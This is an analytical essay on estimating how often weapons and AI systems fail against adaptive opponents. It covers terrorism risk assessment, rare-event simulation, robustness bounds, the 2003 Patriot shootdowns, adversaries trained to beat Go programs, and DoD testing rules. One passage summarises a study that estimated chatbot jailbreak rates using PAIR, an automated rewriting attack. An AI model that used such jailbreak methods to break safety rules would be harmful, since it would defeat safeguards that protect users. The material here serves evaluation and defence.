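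This analogy is less decisive than it seems. If there are thousands of possible attacks, each should have a small probability, even in a perfect analysis. The error is to assign those probabilities without considering how well each attack serves the attacker. Suppose terrorists can choose among 1,000 attacks, one of which would kill 3,000 people and the rest three each. If every attack is equally likely, the expected number of deaths is about six. If the terrorists know which attack is the deadliest and want to kill as many people as possible, it is 3,000.

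The same error can change the ranking of agents, which the National Research Council identified as the assessment's principal product. Suppose experts give a 50% chance that attackers choose an agent that would kill 500 people and a 1% chance that they choose one that would kill 10,000. The milder agent ranks higher, with 250 expected deaths against 100. But attackers who can obtain either agent and know the consequences would choose the deadlier one, which reverses the ranking.

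Parnell, who chaired the committee, published a model of bioterrorism risk with two West Point colleagues in January 2010. According to Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk* (2009), they found that standard risk analysis may not capture the effect of an intelligent attacker's intent. They still considered probabilities useful for assessing attackers' capabilities, targets' vulnerabilities and the consequences of an attack. Similarly, in the weapon example, simulation can estimate the probability of failure under each tactic, but the attacker decides how common each tactic is.

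### The case for keeping the probabilities

In its technical response to a draft of the Council's report, DHS (2008) denied ignoring the fact that attackers are intelligent. It said that intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' goals and decision-making before giving their probabilities, so the probabilities already reflected these. It noted that a member of the Council's own committee had defended the view that probabilities could do so. It also reported that a simpler parallel analysis had confirmed 75% to 80% of the rankings.

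The response also disputed the assumption that terrorists know which choice will cause the most damage. A biological attack takes many steps whose effects are hard to predict, and the US government could not always predict them even after years of modelling. An attacker's choice depends on the damage the attacker expects, and nobody has good data on those expectations. DHS therefore regarded the Council's models as worst-case planning.

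The Council had partly anticipated this objection. It pointed out that if terrorists have some goal other than maximising deaths, a defender who prepares for the deadliest attack will suffer fewer deaths than the model predicts. That is true for a given set of defences. But a defender with a limited budget might spend it defending against an attack that no terrorist knows how to carry out, and remain vulnerable to a simpler one.

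DHS supported its response with a note by Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, two specialists in risk analysis. They argued that every probability, whether it concerns terrorists, earthquakes or machines, depends on what the person giving it knows. Analysts can estimate the probability of each attack under present defences and again after the defences change. For example, if airlines protect their aircraft against shoulder-fired missiles, terrorists will be less inclined to use such missiles, and the analysts should lower the probability of a missile attack.

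Ezell and von Winterfeldt also asked seven leading experts for their views. Five agreed that probabilistic analysis and event trees are useful for terrorism risk, while the other two wanted to add other methods without giving up probabilities. These answers are limited support for the 2006 assessment, because the experts were asked a general question and did not necessarily know how DHS had applied the method. The Council objected to relying on experts' probabilities alone for the attackers' choices, not to all use of event trees.

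Estimating again after each change is sound but hard to do. A defender comparing ten possible investments needs to know how attackers would respond to each, which means ten new sets of expert estimates. If the experts don't write down their reasoning about the attackers, nobody else can work out the new estimates. With a written model of the attackers' decision, the defender can run it for all ten investments, and critics can check its assumptions.

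### What the attacker knows

Ezell, von Winterfeldt and several colleagues repeated their argument in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2010. Brown and Cox (2011) replied with a series of invented examples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Gerald Brown had served on the Council's committee.

Unlike an earthquake, an attacker can respond to a forecast. In the simplest example, a defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work. Only the third-ranked attack can then happen, whichever attack that is. Another attacker might choose the attack the defender considers most likely to succeed, which would make any ranking come true.

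In a more important example, the attacker doesn't need to see the defender's analysis. The attacker can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can either protect one plan's target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both targets lightly, which cuts the deaths at either one to 200,000.

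If the attacker knows only these percentages, the attacker will choose B. Protecting B heavily then saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting both lightly saves 480,000. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, there is a 40% chance that it would not and the attacker will switch to A. Protecting B heavily still saves 540,000 lives on average, but protecting both lightly now saves 576,000. The best defence therefore depends on what the attacker will know when attacking, and the defender's experts may have no information about that.

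In this example, a defender who knows about the attacker's research can still calculate a 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of A, and use those figures to reach the right decision. Brown and Cox accept that such modelling is possible, but they object to analysts estimating the attacker's choice directly from their own information. When the defender doesn't know what research the attacker can do, they recommend choosing a defence that works reasonably well in every plausible case.

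One of their conclusions does not follow from their numbers. They write that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because the attacker will then hold back if neither would work. The chance of an attack does fall from 100% to 72%, but every attack that goes ahead now succeeds. The chance of a successful attack therefore rises from 60% to 72%, and the average damage rises too.

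Past data can also mislead about the conditional failure probabilities. Brown and Cox invented a record of 2,111 attacks by elite and ordinary attackers:

| Attackers | Success rate of attack A | Success rate of attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 50% (500 of 1,000) | 91% (10 of 11) |
| Ordinary | 5% (5 of 100) | 10% (100 of 1,000) |
| All | 46% (505 of 1,100) | 11% (110 of 1,011) |

For both kinds of attacker, B is about twice as likely as A to succeed. But elite attackers almost always used A, so a defender looking only at the totals would conclude that A is four times as dangerous as B. If the defender strengthens the defences against A and the attackers switch to B, the attackers' success rate will roughly double. Testers of a weapon could make the same mistake if skilled opponents favoured one tactic. To avoid it, they would need to define tactics narrowly enough to separate each tactic's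 effectiveness from its users' skill.

### Probabilities derived from the opponent's position

*Adversarial risk analysis* combines parts of both positions. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) describe how the analyst states beliefs about the opponent's goals, capabilities, knowledge and way of reasoning, then solves the decision problem from the opponent's side. Because the analyst is unsure of these inputs, the result is a probability for each action the opponent might take. These probabilities are an output of the analysis, as the Council wanted, and they express the defender's uncertainty, as Ezell and von Winterfeldt wanted. Unlike standard game theory, the method does not assume that both sides share the same knowledge, according to *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance*.

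Applied to the ship's weapon, this approach shows how little the historical share of A is worth. Let k be the probability that the opponent knows about A and will always use it. Otherwise, the opponent uses A once in 10,000 times, as before. The failure probability is then

P_fail = 0.5k + 0.000051(1 − k)

If k is 1%, the failure probability is about 0.5%, or 100 times the historical estimate. Even if k is only 0.01%, the failure probability is twice the historical estimate. To trust that estimate to within a factor of two, the testers would have to be at least 99.99% sure that the opponent doesn't know about A, which is more confidence than most people could justify about an enemy.

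Treating the choice of tactic as uncertain is therefore legitimate, but the uncertainty has to include what the opponent knows, which a count of past engagements leaves out. The resulting failure probability also means something different from a crash rate. With k at 1%, the weapon will almost certainly fail either about once in 20,000 engagements or in half of them. The failure probability of 0.5% is an average of these two cases and is not close to the rate in either. Testers can check a crash rate by driving more miles, but they cannot learn what the opponent knows by simulating more engagements.

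### Ignorant, constrained and hurried opponents

Some opponents cannot choose the best tactic, and assuming that they will can make the estimated failure rate much too high. The effect on the estimate depends on what prevents them from choosing it.

Physical constraints give testers the firmest evidence of how often an opponent can use a tactic. If tactic A requires a particular kind of coastline and only 5% of engagements take place near such a coastline, the opponent cannot raise A's share above 5%. The failure probability is then at most about 2.5%, however much the opponent knows. This limit holds only if the opponent cannot choose where to fight.

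The historical shares can be wrong even when an opponent has no time to compare tactics. If the opponent picks at random from 50 tactics, including A, then A's share is 2%. At that share, A alone contributes 1 percentage point to the failure probability, which is about 200 times the historical estimate.

An opponent in a hurry cannot wait for favourable conditions, but Brown and Cox describe a patient attacker who strikes only when the chance of success is high enough. The weather, normally a disturbance, then becomes part of the attacker's tactic. Suppose a weapon fails once in a million engagements in clear weather and once in a hundred in thick fog, which occurs on one day in a thousand. Its failure probability averaged over the year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Against an attacker who can't control the fog but can wait for it, the probability is 1%, around 900 times higher.

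DHS's main argument was attackers' ignorance, which is strongest when attackers have few chances to learn. Bioterrorist attacks are rare and complicated, so a group can't easily improve by trial and error, but an opponent who repeatedly faces the same weapon can. In the ship example, attackers who use A once in 10,000 engagements without knowing its value will succeed with it once in 20,000 engagements on average. The chance of at least one such success is 50% within about 13,900 engagements, but only 0.5% within 100. An opponent who learns only by accident will therefore probably not discover the weakness in a short conflict.

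The average number of failures can still be far above the historical estimate, because a discovery affects every later engagement. The table assumes that the opponent switches permanently to A after succeeding with it once:

| Engagements | Chance that the opponent discovers A | Expected failures with historical shares | Expected failures if the opponent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.13 |
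| 1,000 | 4.9% | 0.05 | 12 |
| 20,000 | 63% | 1 | 3,700 |

In a campaign of 1,000 engagements, the weapon will most likely have no failures, but the 4.9% chance of a discovery raises the expected number of failures about 240-fold.

These assumptions may make the opponent learn too quickly. One success might look like luck, and the attackers have to work out what they did differently. But when a weapon is very reliable, its rare failures stand out. About 98% of the failures under the historical shares involve A, so an opponent who investigates a single success will usually be looking at the right tactic.

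Deliberate experiments reveal a weakness much faster than accidents do. An opponent with 50 possible tactics could try each one five times in 250 engagements. The chance that A would fail all five times is about 3%. An opponent who captures a weapon or builds a good simulation of it could find the weakness without fighting.

The defenders also learn, and if they withdraw the weapon after its tenth failure, the expected number of failures in 1,000 engagements falls from 12 to no more than about 0.5. That is still around ten times the historical estimate, and the reduction depends on the defenders being able to recognise each failure and do without the weapon while they repair it.

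## What can still be measured against an opponent?

Testers who don't know how often an opponent will use a tactic can still estimate how often the system fails against that tactic. They can also calculate a worst case over many possible distributions, use a simulated opponent to search for damaging tactics, or train an opponent by letting it play against the system.

### One estimate for each tactic

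Importance sampling still gives an unbiased estimate of the probability of failure under each tactic. For the ship's weapon, testers would report a probability of one half under tactic A and one in a million under tactic B, without combining the two.

The largest of these figures is an upper bound on the failure probability for any mixture of the listed tactics, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. But each tactic needs enough runs of its own. Suppose testers spread 3 million plain runs evenly over 50 tactics and see no failures. Each tactic has had 60,000 runs, so by the rule of three the failure probability against the worst tactic could still be 5 in 100,000. To show that this probability is below one in a million, they would need 3 million runs without a failure for each tactic, or 150 million in total.

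Testers have to include everything the opponent can choose in their definition of a tactic. Suppose a weapon fails against 90% of attacks that come in 30 to 40 metres above the sea and against none at other heights. If testers define the tactic as "below 100 metres" and draw the height uniformly at random, they will report a 9% failure rate. An opponent who knows this can fly at 35 metres and succeed 90% of the time.

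### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Some failures of a weapon don't depend on the enemy's choices. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley of the US Army Research Laboratory counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two were these shootdowns, so 18% of the engagements hit friendly aircraft.

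The rate per flight was far lower. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot fire units. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. If every unit could have observed every flight, there were about 2.5 million chances for a mistake, and fewer than one in a million led to a shootdown. The Board concluded that with so many possible observations, even very unlikely failures could cause such incidents.

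The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how several faults combined before a Patriot battery fired on the aircraft. The Tornado's identification system, which should have answered the battery's electronic challenge, had probably lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the airspace. As the Tornado began its descent towards its base, its flight path matched the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

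Importance sampling suits this kind of failure because the coalition planned the flights itself and could measure how often its equipment broke down. Suppose that one flight in 100 fails to answer the challenge, one in 100 matches the missile criteria, and the crew fires in half of the cases where both happen. If these events are independent, 5 in 100,000 flights end in a shootdown, or about two in 41,000. Plain simulation would need 2 million flights to estimate this probability with a relative error of 10%. If testers raise each of the first two probabilities to one half, an eighth of the runs end in a shootdown, each with a weight of 0.0004, and about 700 runs give the same relative error.

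Choosing the inputs would have been difficult. A simulation in which every battery had its codes and communications would have given too low a rate. Some of the necessary evidence existed before the war. The Defense Science Board noted that the identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and according to Hawley, operational tests had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training included little information about it. Commanders could have used a calculated rate to estimate how many shootdowns to expect in a campaign of 41,000 flights, but it would not have revealed an unknown fault.

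The opponent still affects this rate indirectly. The British inquiry found that the missile criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and should have matched the known Iraqi threat more closely. Narrower criteria would protect friendly aircraft but might let through a missile that Iraq was not known to have. Testers can use their own side's flights to estimate how much friendly aircraft would benefit. They can also estimate how often the software would miss each type of missile, but not which type the enemy will fire.

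### A chosen share of attackers

A similar separation appears in research on chatbots. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, estimated how often users would get a language model to break its safety rules, an event known as a jailbreak. They assumed that a fraction η of users are attackers and that the rest cause practically no jailbreaks. The overall rate is then

P(jailbreak) ≈ η × P(jailbreak | attack)

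The attackers used PAIR, an automated method in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites a request for up to 20 turns. It succeeded in 5% to 25% of cases, depending on the turn. With η set to one in a thousand, the overall rate is between 5 and 25 in 100,000.

SCARCE estimates such rates by subset simulation. Its main innovation is to learn a score for how close a response is to a jailbreak, since there is no natural measure of this, as the distance between two cars is for a collision. Its estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%.

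For an opponent, the formula adds little to the two-tactic calculation. The conditional rate of 5% to 25% is high enough that about 1,900 plain trials would measure even the lower figure with a relative error of 10%. The overall rate is small only because Wang, Dong and colleagues multiplied by a small η, which they chose rather than estimated. Choosing a small η may be reasonable for a large population of users in which attackers are a stable minority, but it is less reasonable for a weapon whose enemy can decide to attack every time.

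When they tested a second attack method using the calibration from PAIR, the error was about 42%. It fell to 2.9% after they recalibrated with examples of the new method. Weapons testers should likewise expect to repeat part of their work for each new tactic, even if the scoring method still works.

### The worst case near the base distribution

Testers can look for the highest failure probability under any distribution close to the base distribution, instead of listing tactics. They usually define "close" as within a certain divergence of the base distribution. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the worst case has a simple formula.

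Let p be the failure probability under the base distribution and u the failure probability under another distribution. For a given u, the divergence is smallest if all failures become more common by the same factor, u/p, and all safe scenarios become less common by the same factor, (1 − u)/(1 − p). The divergence is the average logarithm of these factors under the new distribution:

D = u ln(u/p) + (1 − u) ln((1 − u)/(1 − p))

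The worst case within a radius r is the value of u above p for which D equals r. If p is one in a million and r is 0.1, then u is 0.0119. The two terms of D are about 0.112 and −0.012, which add up to 0.1. A failure probability of one in a million could therefore be as high as 1.2%, nearly 12,000 times larger.

| Radius | Worst case for a failure probability of one in a million |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
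| 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 0.001 | 0.023% |
| 0.0000004 | 0.0002%, or 2 in a million |

A radius of 0.1 is not extreme, since moving the centre of a normal disturbance by 0.45 standard deviations produces a divergence of 0.1. If the system fails when the disturbance exceeds a threshold, this shift raises the failure probability from 1 in a million to 8.3 in a million. The worst case is much higher because it leaves nearly all of the distribution unchanged and moves about 1% of the probability into the failure region.

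Making the system safer hardly improves the bound. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) shows that the worst case falls only in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the failure probability. If engineers reduce p from one in a million to one in a billion, the bound for a radius of 0.1 falls from 1.2% to 0.7%.

A much smaller radius gives a useful bound but is hard to justify. To keep the worst case within a factor of two, testers would have to know that the true distribution's divergence from their own is at most about 0.0000004. When they fit a model with one unknown parameter to n independent recordings, its average divergence from the truth is about 1/(2n), so they would need about 1.3 million recordings even if the model had the right form.

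For an opponent, the bound can overstate the failure rate for one tactic and exclude another. In the ship example, if the opponent always uses tactic A instead of once in 10,000 times, the divergence is 9.2. At that radius, the formula gives a worst-case failure rate of 95%, but the weapon fails half the time against A. Tactic C has zero probability under the base distribution, so its divergence is infinite and no finite radius includes it.

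### Narrower sets of distributions

Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, explain why the Kullback–Leibler divergence suits rare events poorly. It limits only the average of the logarithm of the density ratio, while rare events also depend on that logarithm's extreme values. They use *Rényi divergences*, which limit averages of powers of the ratio. If L is the new density divided by the base density, then for any α above 1

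u ≤ p^(1 − 1/α) × E[L^α]^(1/α)

where E is the average over the base distribution. For the shift of 0.45 standard deviations, the best choice of α is about 12, and the bound is 9.5 in a million. This is close to the true value of 8.3 and far below 1.2%.

The improvement requires knowledge of the extremes, because an average of the twelfth power of L depends mainly on scenarios that testers have almost never recorded. Birrell and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with 124 recorded lifetimes of lithium-ion batteries, very few of which fall in the tails. Testers can instead assume that no scenario becomes more than ten times as common, which limits the failure probability to ten times its original value. But Birrell and colleagues reject such a limit in many cases, because it assumes that extreme events are at least as rare as in the original model.

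These methods work better for small errors in a known parameter. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) derives a limit on how quickly a rare event's probability can change as a parameter changes. Under this limit, shifting the mean of a normally distributed disturbance by a hundredth of a standard deviation changes a probability of one in a million by at most about 5.3%. If failure occurs when the disturbance exceeds a threshold, the actual change is about 5%. A standard statistical inequality would allow a change of 1,000%.

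Another approach measures how far scenarios move instead of how much their probabilities change. The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other. The set of distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the original can include some with a new tactic, if that tactic is physically similar to an old one, so this method suits an opponent who adapts better than divergences do.

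*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (2026) applies importance sampling to this problem. For convex failure sets, the worst-case failure probability equals the probability of an enlarged failure set under the base distribution, so testers can estimate it without simulating every alternative distribution. For a normal disturbance with a failure threshold of 4, allowing an average movement of 0.01 standard deviations lowers the effective threshold to 2.41. This raises the failure probability about 250-fold, from 3.2 to about 800 in 100,000, because the worst case moves only scenarios that are already close to failure. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) likewise finds that Wasserstein sets are excessively pessimistic about extreme events.

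To enlarge the failure set correctly, testers also need to know how quickly a change in the disturbance can reduce the safety margin. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) assumes a known limit on this rate, called a Lipschitz constant. Engineers can derive this constant for a braking car from its physics, but a camera-based classifier's output may change abruptly after a tiny change in the image.

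### Searching with the opponent's costs

Testers can adapt adaptive stress testing to search for tactics. In the standard version, the learning agent loses reward for improbable disturbances. For an opponent, that term is misleading, because an unusual manoeuvre may be easy to perform. Testers can replace it with what the manoeuvre costs the opponent, and forbid anything the opponent can't do. The search then looks for the tactic a that maximises

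V × P(failure | a) − c(a)

where c(a) is the cost of the tactic and V is what a success is worth to the opponent, in the same units. The agent controls the opponent's moves, while sensor noise and other chance events stay random. If it controlled the noise too, it would find attacks that work only with impossible luck.

Which attack an opponent prefers depends on V, the value it places on a success. Suppose one attack uses 2 missiles and succeeds half the time, and another uses 10 missiles and succeeds 80% of the time. If V is 20 missiles, the smaller attack is better, with an expected net value of 8 missiles against 6. If V is 40 missiles, the larger attack is better, by 22 to 18. Since testers rarely know what a success is worth to an enemy, they could report the most damaging tactic found for each missile budget.

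If a tactic makes the simulated system fail, that system has a weakness, however the search found the tactic. Testers can then estimate the conditional failure probability, which is the chance that the system fails when the opponent uses that tactic, but they need new runs that weren't part of the search. If a search tries 1,000 tactics 100 times each, and the system has a 1% chance of failing in every run, the tactic that looks best will probably show at least five failures by chance. That suggests a failure rate at least five times too high. The estimate from new runs is also an approximate lower limit on the failure probability that the best possible opponent could achieve.

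A search that finds nothing gives no upper limit, because it may have got stuck far from the best tactic, as Koren and colleagues warned. To draw a conclusion from failed searches, testers need to assume a minimum chance of success. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) assumes that each attempt has at least a certain probability of finding a weakness if one remains. If that probability is 10%, the chance that 29 independent attempts all miss an existing weakness is less than 5%. If it is 0.1%, the same confidence takes about 3,000 attempts.

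Testers could estimate this probability by planting faults in the system and counting how often the search finds them. That would be useful evidence, but planted faults may be easier to find than the ones nobody has thought of.

### Opponents trained against Go programs

The clearest experiments with trained opponents come from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained an adversary, another Go-playing program, by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

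Their first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. When KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead, the adversary won 99.9% of games by getting KataGo to end the game too early. After the researchers changed KataGo's rules for passing, the same adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A second adversary, trained against the repaired program, found a different weakness. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo often estimated its own chance of winning at over 99% until just before the capture. The new adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo did not look ahead. It won 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move but lacked the passing repair, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.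 Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

The adversary that exploited KataGo's weakness lost to human amateurs. Conventional testing had missed this weakness, even though it was serious. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and Go players had used it since 2019, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

### Defences that did not last

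Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to protect such programs. KataGo's developers had already added positions from known attacks to its training. Tseng and colleagues also trained a version through nine rounds of attack and defence, and built a new program around a different kind of neural network. In each case, they trained new adversaries against the protected program:

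| Defence | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on known attacks, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different kind of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

All four adversaries used variants of the ring attack. Another adversary found an unrelated trick that led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. That adversary trained with 6% of the computation used to train the December 2023 version of KataGo, and won 91% of games against that version playing at 512 positions per move.

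The defences did help against attacks the programs had already seen. After nine rounds, the program lost only a few percent of games to earlier adversaries. But its defence did not generalise across ring attacks, even though the differences between them are minor to a human player. The repairs worked more like separate fixes for each attack than like one fix for a whole family, and separate fixes require far more testing. If an opponent has 100 possible attacks and testers sample them at random, repairing each one separately takes about 519 samples on average. If the attacks form ten equal families and one repair protects against a whole family, it takes about 29.

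The same experiment shows that a failed search can mislead. In rounds five, six and eight, the new adversary did relatively badly against the program it was meant to beat. A tester who stopped there might have concluded that the defence worked. But the ninth adversary, which trained for longer, could beat all the earlier versions of the program, even when they examined many positions per move. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck. They also trained a separate adversary against the final program. It won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096, whereas the ninth adversary won 42% at 65,536.

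*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a similar result for programs that play a card game. Programs that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to exploit them, so a program's strength against ordinary opponents was a poor guide to its weaknesses. The experiment used only one training run for each program.

### Evaluating an equilibrium

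Game theory offers a way to choose a defence that no listed tactic can exploit. Suppose a weapon has two modes, and testers have estimated its failure probability against two kinds of attack:

| Weapon's mode | Low attack | High attack |
|---|---|---|
| Watches high | 40% | 10% |
| Watches low | 5% | 30% |

If the weapon always watches low, the opponent attacks high and succeeds 30% of the time. If the weapon chooses at random, watching high 45% of the time and low 55%, it fails in about 21% of engagements against either attack. No other mixture of modes gives the defender a lower worst-case failure rate. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Importance sampling can estimate the failure rates in the table, and the equilibrium calculation then removes the need to guess which attack the opponent will choose.

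The 21% limit applies only to the attacks in the table. If a third attack succeeds 60% of the time against both modes, the true worst case is 60%. In a large game, nobody can list every strategy, so researchers use methods that add strategies during training. In *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), for example, each side repeatedly trains a new reply to the opponent's existing strategies and adds it to its own collection.

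*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested programs from several such methods by training an exploiter against each one. Most were harder to exploit than a program trained without an opponent. But the exploiters eventually won more than half of their games against every program, which shows that none was close to an equilibrium. If an exploiter had failed to do this, it would not have shown that the program was close to one, because the exploiter might only have needed more training or a better method.

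### From board games to weapons

Attacking a weapon would usually be harder for an enemy than attacking KataGo was for researchers. The Go adversaries could play as often as they liked, lose without consequences and train against a program that never changed. An enemy facing a missile defence may get a few dozen attempts, often without learning why one failed, and the defender may update the software between attempts. Missiles also cannot repeat a manoeuvre as exactly as a program can place a stone.

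Limited access weakened the Go attack when a program carried it out. Without further training, the adversary that beat KataGo won only 6.1% of games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. But one of the researchers, an expert player, learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, this researcher won over 90% of games against a KataGo program that someone else ran online, and also beat Leela Zero. An enemy who understands the principle of an attack may therefore need little access to the particular weapon, so the adversary's low win rates against the other programs may understate the risk to the defender.

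In other ways, a Go program is easier to defend than a weapon. The rules limit the possible moves, both players see the whole board, and the program is far stronger than any human. A weapon's opponent can use decoys, jam sensors or attack in ways the simulator does not include. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that a system can perform very well on average and still nearly always lose to a particular tactic, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely an enemy is to find such a tactic during a war.

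Unlike the enemy, the defender has access to the real software and can train an adversary against it before deployment. To judge how dangerous a discovered tactic is, testers could repeat the training with only the information and number of attempts that an enemy might have. If this weaker adversary succeeds, the defender should assume that the enemy can too, but its failure doesn't rule out success by a more skilful enemy with the same information.

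## What do military testers require, and which of these methods do they use?

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets testing requirements for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". They must also show that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commanders intend, and that it is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

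The words "realistic and practicable" refer to what an enemy could do, however rarely enemies have done it. On that reading, testers of the ship's weapon would have to include tactic A even though attackers had used it only once in 10,000 engagements. They could omit tactics that no enemy can carry out, but they would need good intelligence to identify those tactics.

The directive specifies no numerical failure rate or confidence level. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", and ties the standard of testing to the harm an unintended attack could do. Individual weapons programmes can set their own figures, which need not be public. In civil aviation, by contrast, EUROCONTROL could compare its estimate for TCAS with a tolerable rate of about one collision per billion flight hours.

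### Failures that include decoys and jamming

The Department of Defense defines a failure as any actual or perceived loss of a weapon's intended function. Its list of possible causes includes coding errors, human mistakes, jamming, false signals and decoys. A failure probability under this definition depends partly on what the enemy does, so testers cannot state one without assuming something about enemy tactics.

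The definition also limits what "minimising" failures means. The department asks for an acceptable level of unintended engagements in a weapon that can still do its job, since a weapon could avoid them all by never firing. Suppose one setting of an air defence weapon stops 99% of enemy missiles and fires on one friendly flight in 10,000. A stricter setting stops 95% and fires on one friendly flight in 100,000. Over 41,000 friendly flights, as in Iraq in 2003, the stricter setting reduces the expected number of shootdowns from 4.1 to 0.41. It also lets through 0.4 more missiles on average if the enemy launches ten, and 40 more if the enemy launches a thousand. Testers can measure how each setting performs against known missiles, but the better choice depends on how many the enemy will launch.

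Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. A modified version of an approved weapon needs new approval if its algorithms or the "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ substantially. The department therefore recognises that a change in the enemy's tactics can make earlier tests inadequate. It also requires monitoring after a weapon enters service, to identify when changes in the weapon or its surroundings make more testing necessary.

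Some defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review. They include weapons that protect crewed ships or bases from sudden or massed attacks, provided an operator supervises them and they fire at equipment rather than people. The ship's weapon in the earlier example could qualify, but its developers would still have to meet the testing requirements.

### An update due in September 2026

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. No public report of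 a new version seems to have appeared by the start of December, so the requirements described here are from the January 2023 version.

The White House also asked for standard methods of testing AI for national security within 120 days, and for plans for an AI test range if money is available. Its memorandum distinguishes reliability from robustness, a difference that a single failure rate can hide. Reliability is the ability to perform without failure "under given conditions", and testers can measure it with importance sampling once they have expressed those conditions as a base distribution. Robustness includes performance outside the intended operating conditions, where that distribution no longer applies.

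A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid revision and asked how the department would limit them if the new version sped up fielding or compressed testing. Cutting a small test programme weakens the evidence quickly. The 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 14% after twenty missile firings without a failure, and 26% after ten.

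A Senate defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety testing with Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. To calculate failure rates from the incident reports, Congress would also need to know the number of opportunities for failure. For example, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 were frequent as a share of engagements but rare as a share of flights.

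### Rules for operational testing

Operational testing examines whether a system works in realistic missions with the people who will use it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to do this for systems that are autonomous or use AI. It focuses on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. The manual would therefore not cover a weapon whose software learned by playing against itself, as KataGo did, but the directive would still apply.

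Testers must "characterize and quantify, where possible" the risks to users and missions. Their plans must include simulation, partly to cover "infrequent and dangerous conditions". Importance sampling is designed for such conditions, but the manual's procedures do not mention it, rare-event estimation or adaptive stress testing. They also set no maximum failure rate, leaving each programme to define the performance its software must reach. Military testers may still use these methods. A programme can adopt a method that no department-wide rule names, and its use might not be public because many weapons test results are classified.

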